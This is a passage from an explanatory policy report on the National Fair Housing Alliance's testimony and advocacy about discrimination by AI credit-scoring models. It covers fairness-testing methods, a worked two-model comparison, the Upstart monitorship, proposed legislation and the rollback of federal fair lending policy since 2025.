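In her 2021 statement, Rice says that training on such data would make a model "unbiased or less discriminatory", but concedes that these techniques are hard to justify rigorously. She instead proposes an experiment in which lenders would approve a fraction of the applicants they would normally decline and share the losses according to "some formula".

Suppose lenders decline 10,000 people whose predicted default rate is 20%, then approve 500 of them at random. If 60 default, the true rate is about 12% and the model overestimated the risk. If 100 default, the prediction was accurate for the group as a whole, though the results might still show that it was wrong for some kinds of applicant. The choice has to be random, which Rice doesn't specify. If lenders pick the most promising 500, they will learn little about the other 9,500.

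If each default costs $6,000, 100 of them cost $600,000 before counting interest from the borrowers who repay. Twenty lenders sharing this equally would pay $30,000 each, and might pass some of it on to customers. The borrowers who default would also damage their credit files. Girouard made the general point at the hearing that lending to someone who will fail to repay "is not doing any good for them". This objection is awkward for NFHA because it argues that bad loans are one of the ways people's credit files were damaged. The objection is most serious for mortgages, where the borrower can lose a home and federal law requires lenders to assess the ability to repay.

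Saleh suggested using a "credit enhancement", such as a guarantee against some of the losses, to encourage lenders to serve groups missing from their data. If the government provided it, taxpayers would bear part of the cost.

There seems to be no example of an industry-wide loan pool like the one Rice described. Individual lenders have sometimes approved small samples of applicants below their usual cut-off to see how they repay. When Saleh raised subsidies, Rice mentioned a Canadian programme that subsidises insurance for people whom ordinary insurers decline, and said it had helped to build a better dataset. She did not name the programme or give its results, and insurance is only an analogy for lending.

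She also suggests a cheaper source of data, the records of state housing finance agencies and community development financial institutions, which are lenders with a mission to serve poorer areas. Both have already lent to many of the people missing from other lenders' data. But their borrowers may have had more support or easier terms, so the results might not carry over to an ordinary bank.

### Using race to test a model

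A lender must know or estimate its applicants' race to measure a racial gap. Rice therefore wants protected-class data kept out of lending decisions but available to "build and test" models. Mortgage lenders must collect this data by law, but most other lenders do not, as Rieke noted, and federal rules generally forbid them to ask for it. They often estimate race from surnames and addresses instead, which introduces errors.

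Testing a finished model is the easy part legally. "Building" is more contentious, because it can mean several things. Rice's July 2024 statement sorts fairness methods by when a lender applies them:

- **Before training**, the lender changes the data, for example by giving more weight to groups with few records.
- **During training**, it changes the model's goal. An ordinary model minimises its prediction error, E. A fairness-constrained one might minimise E + λD, where D is the gap between groups and λ is how much the lender cares about it. At λ = 0 the gap doesn't count, and a higher λ usually means a smaller gap and more error.
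- **After training**, it changes how it uses the output, often with a different cut-off for each group.

Separate cut-offs are the clearest legal problem. If a lender approves Black applicants with scores above 620 but requires 660 from white applicants, two people with a score of 640 get different answers because of their race. A few pages later, Rice herself gives worse outcomes for "similarly-situated individuals" as an example of disparate treatment. She doesn't point out the conflict. (ECOA does allow special-purpose credit programmes for disadvantaged groups in limited circumstances.)

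The other methods can produce a model that doesn't use an applicant's race as an input, but the lender has still used race in designing it. A critic could cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 employment case in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out a promotion test because too few Black candidates had passed. A lender could reply that it chose its model before scoring anyone, so no applicant lost a result they had already earned. That is a good answer, but *Ricci* did not settle whether it holds for lending models.

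### Choosing between two models

The least contentious method is to build several models without race as a variable and compare them. Hayes explained in 2021 that lenders using traditional models add, drop or swap variables to find a version with similar performance and a smaller gap. Machine learning lets them try many more combinations, so he expected the search to work better. He also told Representative Ayanna Pressley that a lender should be very hesitant to use a model it can't explain. Koide said FinRegLab was testing tools meant to explain such models.

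In an example with invented numbers, a lender has 8,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants and is choosing between two models. It earns $400 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 60% (4,800) | 59% (4,720) |
| Black applicants approved | 42% (840) | 48% (960) |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Defaults among approved borrowers | 5.0% (282) | 5.2% (295) |
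| Profit | $733,200 | $679,000 |

Model B approves 120 more Black applicants and 80 fewer white ones. It also raises the ratio above 0.80, a rule of thumb from employment law that isn't binding in lending. Its accuracy is only slightly lower, but profit falls by about 7%, partly because of 13 extra defaults.

Whether the law requires the lender to choose B depends on how one reads the disparate impact test. Under the official ECOA commentary that Wu quoted in 2019, the test is whether a business need "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. B fails if "as well" means equally well, because it earns less, but it may pass if "reasonably" leaves room for a small loss. The loss is also uncertain, because with nearly 300 expected defaults, chance alone could easily move the total by about 16 in either direction, more than the difference between the models.

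In practice the lender decides first, and a regulator or court may review the decision later. Saleh said that most lenders look for a fairer model by removing credit scores, which almost always makes the model fairer but less profitable, and then write a justification for keeping the original. He said that newer tools had often raised approvals for protected groups by 10% to 30% without increasing risk, but he sells such tools and cited no study at the hearing. Hayes thought more highly of existing tests, writing that they had proved "critical in reducing credit inequalities", though he agreed that many companies did no testing.

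Bill Foster, the task force's chair, proposed avoiding the trade-off by having the government pay lenders to use the fairer model. In this example it would have to pay $54,200. Without a subsidy, someone has to decide how much lost profit is reasonable. Hayes wanted regulators to publish their testing methods, Saleh wanted guidance on the trade-off, and Girouard wanted standard tests. Girouard's company, Upstart, had worked with the CFPB for years before receiving a letter about its model, and he called this process "not scalable".

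Upstart also became the best-documented case of the disagreement. Pressley cited an investigation by consumer advocates, who said the company charged graduates of historically Black colleges more for loans. Girouard called its conclusions inaccurate. He said Upstart's model approved 32% more people than a traditional one and had helped banks approve 34% more Black borrowers over three years. The similar figures suggest that lending increased substantially for everyone but the relative gap changed little. Hayes likewise wrote in a statement that wider access can still leave a disparate impact if lenders distribute it unequally.

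Hayes's firm, Relman Colfax, examined Upstart's model as an independent monitor under an agreement with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center. The monitorship ended in 2024 with the firm and Upstart unable to agree on how to judge whether a less discriminatory alternative, one with a smaller gap for Black applicants, was accurate enough to meet Upstart's business needs.

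Later research suggests that better mathematics would not have resolved this. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas show that a model can appear fairer and equally accurate on the data a lender already has, but turn out not to be for new applicants. They found limits on how efficiently a lender can search for alternatives, but none severe enough to excuse it from trying. They concluded that a less discriminatory algorithm can't be defined by numbers alone, and that the law will have to rely on a standard of reasonableness.

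## What did NFHA ask Congress and regulators to do, and what happened?

NFHA's view of who should set a legal standard of reasonableness changed. In 2019, Rice mostly wanted credit bureaus and scoring companies to change their own practices. By 2024, she wanted regulators to publish testing standards and Congress to pass a national AI law. Congress has not passed one, and since 2025 federal agencies have abandoned much of the fair lending policy she had asked them to strengthen.

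### From the credit bureaus to a national AI law

Few of the 2019 requests needed legislation. Rice wanted the bureaus to rewrite their contracts so that any lender that lost or settled a discrimination or fraud case had to correct its customers' records immediately. Such a clause might have helped Countrywide's borrowers, but it is unclear what a correct record would be. If a borrower did stop paying an abusive loan, the entry is already accurate, so the bureau would have to delete or flag it rather than correct it. The clause might also make lenders less willing to settle. Rice went further and asked the bureaus to "turn off" entries that might result from discrimination, but a bureau can't identify those entries without a court's finding.

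She also objected that when a consumer disputes an entry, the bureau asks the lender to investigate and accepts its answer, so the consumer may have to sue to get any further. Her other requests included rejecting data from lenders that report only negative information. She wanted scoring companies to test their formulas for disparate impact and adopt less discriminatory alternatives.

By May 2021 Rice was asking regulators and Congress to do more. She wanted companies to look for bias at every stage of a model's development and use, from choosing data to monitoring after launch. Five financial regulators had just asked the public for information about AI, and she complained that they had put fair lending at the end of their questions, as if it were separate from other risks. She also asked for fair housing training for regulators and technical staff, and for the release of more data on individual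 mortgages.

NFHA also called for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how regulators enforce fair lending law. Rice said the GAO had last done this in 1996, but it published another such review in 2009, which criticised gaps in the data and the division of enforcement among many agencies.

Rice's model for regulation was the European Commission's draft AI Act, published two weeks earlier. The draft classed systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk. Their makers would have to check training data for bias, provide for human oversight and certify compliance before release. They could also process data on protected characteristics to detect bias, much as Rice wanted American lenders to do. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide revenue. Rice acknowledged the criticism that the draft relied too much on companies assessing themselves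 and gave individuals no right to sue.

In July 2024, Rice asked every agency with fair lending powers to declare that discrimination by an AI model is illegal, even if the lender bought the model from someone else. She also asked them to act against lenders with weak controls and to say which testing methods they accept. In 2021, Hayes had told the House that the agencies had been in "learning mode" for a few years. Rice used the same phrase three years later and added that they had still issued no guidance after their 2021 request for information.

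Rice also wanted a comprehensive AI law that would require companies to audit their systems regularly, search for less discriminatory alternatives and replace discriminatory systems with fairer ones. Consumers would own their personal data and get plain-language explanations of automated decisions, with advice on how to improve the outcome. Companies would have to use privacy-protecting techniques and offer a human alternative when technology failed. Her example was the CrowdStrike software failure, which had grounded flights and disrupted banks four days earlier. The law would also address broadband access and foreign technology.

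This was closer to a list of aims than a bill. Rice didn't say how often lenders should run audits, which agency would enforce the law, or how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model.

### The case against new rules

At the 2021 hearing, Anthony Gonzalez of Ohio, the task force's senior Republican, warned Rice and the other witnesses that overregulation could have "a chilling effect" on useful technology. He thought AI could help lenders find good borrowers whom traditional methods miss. Van Taylor, a Texas Republican who had spent 12 years on a bank's board, argued that costly rules would raise the price of credit. Girouard agreed that rules can add costs, but said they can also provide clarity that helps companies adopt new technology. He complained that a bank may answer to several regulators with differing views.

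Trey Hollingsworth, an Indiana Republican, argued that the market was already pushing lenders toward fairer lending, because they make money by finding creditworthy people whom their competitors overlook. Lenders do have that incentive, but it disappears when the fairer model earns less, as Model B did. There is also some evidence that lenders needed outside pressure. Research by Emily Black, Miranda Bogen and colleagues, cited by the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026), found that much of lenders' effective fair lending work rested on regulators' expectations and supervision.

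Senator Lummis was more concerned about scope. In January 2024 she told Rice and the other witnesses about a proposed Securities and Exchange Commission rule on predictive technology, which she said was broad enough to cover basic spreadsheets. NFHA's definition of AI has the same problem, since it includes any computerised analysis that follows fixed rules. Under that definition, a small lender would be using AI if its spreadsheet added points for income and subtracted them for debt. If an outside audit cost $50,000, a lender making 200 loans a year would pay $250 per loan, while one making 50,000 would pay $1. Congress could exempt small lenders or let them share audits, but Rice proposed neither.

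At the July 2024 hearing, McHenry, by then the committee's chair, said lawmakers should be careful to get legislation right rather than rush it, PYMNTS reported. Democrats were more worried about harm from systems already in use. Steven Horsford of Nevada warned of "automated redlining" by systems that rely on biased or outdated data, according to MeriTalk.

NFHA's main answer to the cost objection is that disparate impact law does not require lenders to sacrifice legitimate business needs. Rice wrote in her July statement that it only requires them to avoid harming protected classes "unnecessarily". This describes existing law fairly, but it is a weaker defence of the law she was proposing. In a lawsuit, courts normally consider alternatives only after the plaintiff has shown that a policy harms a protected class. Rice's proposal would require every company to keep searching for alternatives,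 even if no one had shown that its model did harm.

Rice also told the Senate in January 2024 that the trade-off might be avoidable. NFHA and Saleh's company, FairPlay, had just published research on "distribution matching", a method that she said could optimise a model for both fairness and accuracy. If it worked generally, her proposal would cost lenders much less. But later work by Laufer and colleagues gives reason to check whether such gains last with new applicants.

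### What followed the testimony

The House passed a credit reporting bill, the Comprehensive CREDIT Act, by 221 votes to 189 in January 2020, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have cut the time that most negative entries stay on credit reports from seven years to four and helped victims of predatory lending restore their credit. Waters had been sponsoring similar bills since 2014, so Rice's testimony supported an existing plan.

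Medical debt followed a similar path. Rice had mentioned medical collections as one cause of the racial wealth gap, but did not include them in her formal requests in 2019. In 2022 and 2023, the credit bureaus voluntarily removed paid medical collections and those under $500. The CFPB issued a rule in January 2025 to remove the remaining medical debts from the credit reports that lenders use. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule that July, after the CFPB's new leadership joined the industry plaintiffs in asking for this.

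The committee did not go beyond a staff report on AI, which it released on 18 July 2024. The release listed six Democrats and six Republicans as members of the committee's bipartisan working group (House Financial Services Committee, 2024). Four of the Democrats (Waters, Sylvia Garcia, Ayanna Pressley and Sean Casten) had attended Rice's 2021 hearing, and Garcia had sent Rice written questions afterwards. None of the Republicans had attended. According to the National Law Review (2024), the group held six roundtables with agencies and industry, and the committee was very unlikely to pass legislation before that Congress ended.

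The staff agreed with NFHA that using AI "does not exempt market participants from their obligations under the law". They also told regulators to use their enforcement powers and to examine "alternative compliance processes", which a lender might read as an invitation to ask for lighter rules. Akin Gump's *House Financial Services Committee Examines AI Use Cases* (2024) describes how leaders of both parties echoed the report's recommendations at the hearing. Rice's July testimony, which quoted the report, came too late to influence it. Her earlier work may have influenced it, but there is no direct evidence.

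McHenry and Waters then introduced two measures on AI in finance and housing, one of them a resolution by McHenry. The House Financial Services Committee's *McHenry, Waters Lead Bipartisan Efforts Highlighting the Impact of AI* (2024) announced both on 2 December. Neither became law before the Congress ended a month later.

NFHA had more success with home valuations. In July 2024 federal regulators finished a rule that requires mortgage lenders to have controls on automated valuation models, including controls to ensure that the models comply with anti-discrimination law. Congress had ordered standards for these models in 2010, but the regulators chose to add the one on discrimination. NFHA and many others had submitted comments on the rule in 2022 and 2023. Rice welcomed the rule but pointed out that it gives consumers no right to sue.

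She had also asked for the release of appraisal data. Three months after her July testimony, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) published a sample of individual appraisal records. The agency had been publishing summaries since 2022, so it was probably already working on the release before she testified.

The GAO has examined parts of what Rice asked it to review. It published reports on AI in financial services in May 2025 and on homebuying technology in September 2025. In the second, it recommended that the FHFA tell Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in writing how to comply with fair lending requirements. The FHFA neither agreed nor disagreed, and the recommendation was still open in August 2026, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance. Neither report is the broad review of fair lending enforcement that Rice requested, and nothing shows that her request led to them.

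The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Credit scoring remained in the high-risk category, and the final version added a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions for people significantly affected by them. The duties for credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, more than six years after Rice recommended the draft to Congress.

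The clearest evidence that Rice influenced a lawmaker comes from Senator Lummis, who said that before Rice visited her office she "never even would've considered" that AI could reinforce bad behaviour. But that was a private meeting, and it did not change the law.

### The reversal since 2025

Several of the policies that Rice wanted to build on were executive decisions, which a new administration could undo. She told the House in 2024 that NFHA had contributed to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which encouraged regulators to have lenders test their models for bias. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The main changes to fair lending policy came later:

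| Date | Who acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | President Trump | Ordered agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority |
| May 2025 | CFPB | Withdrew guidance on explaining credit denials by complex algorithms |
| July 2025 | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | Stopped examining national banks for disparate impact |
| January 2026 | Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) | Proposed removing disparate impact from its Fair Housing Act regulations |
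| February 2026 | FHFA | Repealed its fair lending regulation for Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks |
| April 2026 | HUD | Withdrew guidance on advertising homes and loans through digital platforms |
| April 2026 | CFPB | Removed references to disparate impact from its ECOA regulation |
| August 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Said it would stop pursuing disparate impact under ECOA |

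These changes matter less for mortgages than for other loans. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision on the Fair Housing Act still stands, so a mortgage applicant can sue over a model that causes unnecessary racial harm, even if HUD deletes its regulation. A car buyer can rely only on ECOA, and would now have to persuade a court that the statute itself forbids disparate impact, without a supporting regulation. NFHA's lawsuit against the CFPB could therefore have its largest effect on car loans, credit cards and other lending outside housing.

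The loss of the CFPB guidance is less serious, because ECOA and its regulation still require lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons for a denial. The guidance had made clear that a model's complexity did not excuse a lender from this duty. Without it, lenders have less help in working out how to explain complex models.

The FHFA repealed more, including its requirements that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac report regularly on fair lending, plan improvements and have officers certify compliance. The agency also ended support for special-purpose credit programmes, which Bailey told the House had reduced costs for 57,282 borrowers by $82 million between 2022 and 2024. That averages about $1,430 per borrower.

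States could fill some of the gap, but the administration is trying to limit them too. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that sought a single national policy on AI and criticised Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination. In response, the FTC proposed a policy statement in July 2026 asserting that federal law against deceptive practices overrides state laws that require safeguards against AI bias. A policy statement can't repeal a state law, but a company could cite it in court.

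The National Fair Housing Alliance told the FTC that the agency had not shown any deception and had relied on flawed data. It also argued that state fair lending laws had coexisted with the federal law for decades. That second point is one of its better arguments, because the FTC would have to explain why a rule against biased lending becomes deceptive when a lender uses AI.

### What NFHA wants now

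NFHA now spends much of its effort defending rules that it wanted to extend in 2024. In December 2025 Bailey asked the House committee for closer oversight of the administration and for Waters's Housing Crisis Response Act, which mainly concerns the supply and cost of homes. She said the CFPB was proposing to "gut" a rule that lets women borrow without a husband's signature. The CFPB did propose cutting back the regulation that contains this protection, but it left the protection itself in place and targeted disparate impact, special-purpose credit programmes and the ban on discouraging applicants.

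The National Fair Housing Alliance discussed AI in more detail in its August 2026 letter to Waters. It still wants independent audits before and after a company starts using a model, and it wants the company to choose the least discriminatory model that meets its purpose. It also wants AI systems that ECOA doesn't cover to be subject to ECOA's duty to explain decisions.

A newer suggestion is for companies to publish a list of the variables a model considers, or to keep one for regulators to inspect. This would take little effort and would reveal whether a model uses a variable such as arrest records. It would help less with the problem NFHA has described since 2019, in which ordinary variables such as credit history reflect the effects of past discrimination.

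NFHA also opposes giving one regulator sole authority over AI in lending, because that regulator might do nothing. It points to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when federal banking agencies often stopped states from enforcing their own consumer protection and fair lending laws. It wants states to keep their powers and wants stable funding for the private groups that investigate discrimination. NFHA has an interest in the funding request, since many of its members depend on federal grants. As proof of what such groups can do, it cites the Facebook settlement and a 2026 settlement over tenant screening, neither of which tested a lender's underwriting model.

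Waters had asked who should be liable when a financial company's AI breaks the law, and whether some companies should get a "safe harbour" (protection from liability under set conditions). NFHA replied that developers, vendors and the companies using a system should all be liable according to their roles, and that there was no basis for exempting vendors. It did not propose a safe harbour for lenders that test their models in good faith. Saleh had asked for something close to that at the May 2021 hearing where Rice testified, urging policymakers to ease the fear of liability for lenders that search thoroughly for disparities and fairer models.
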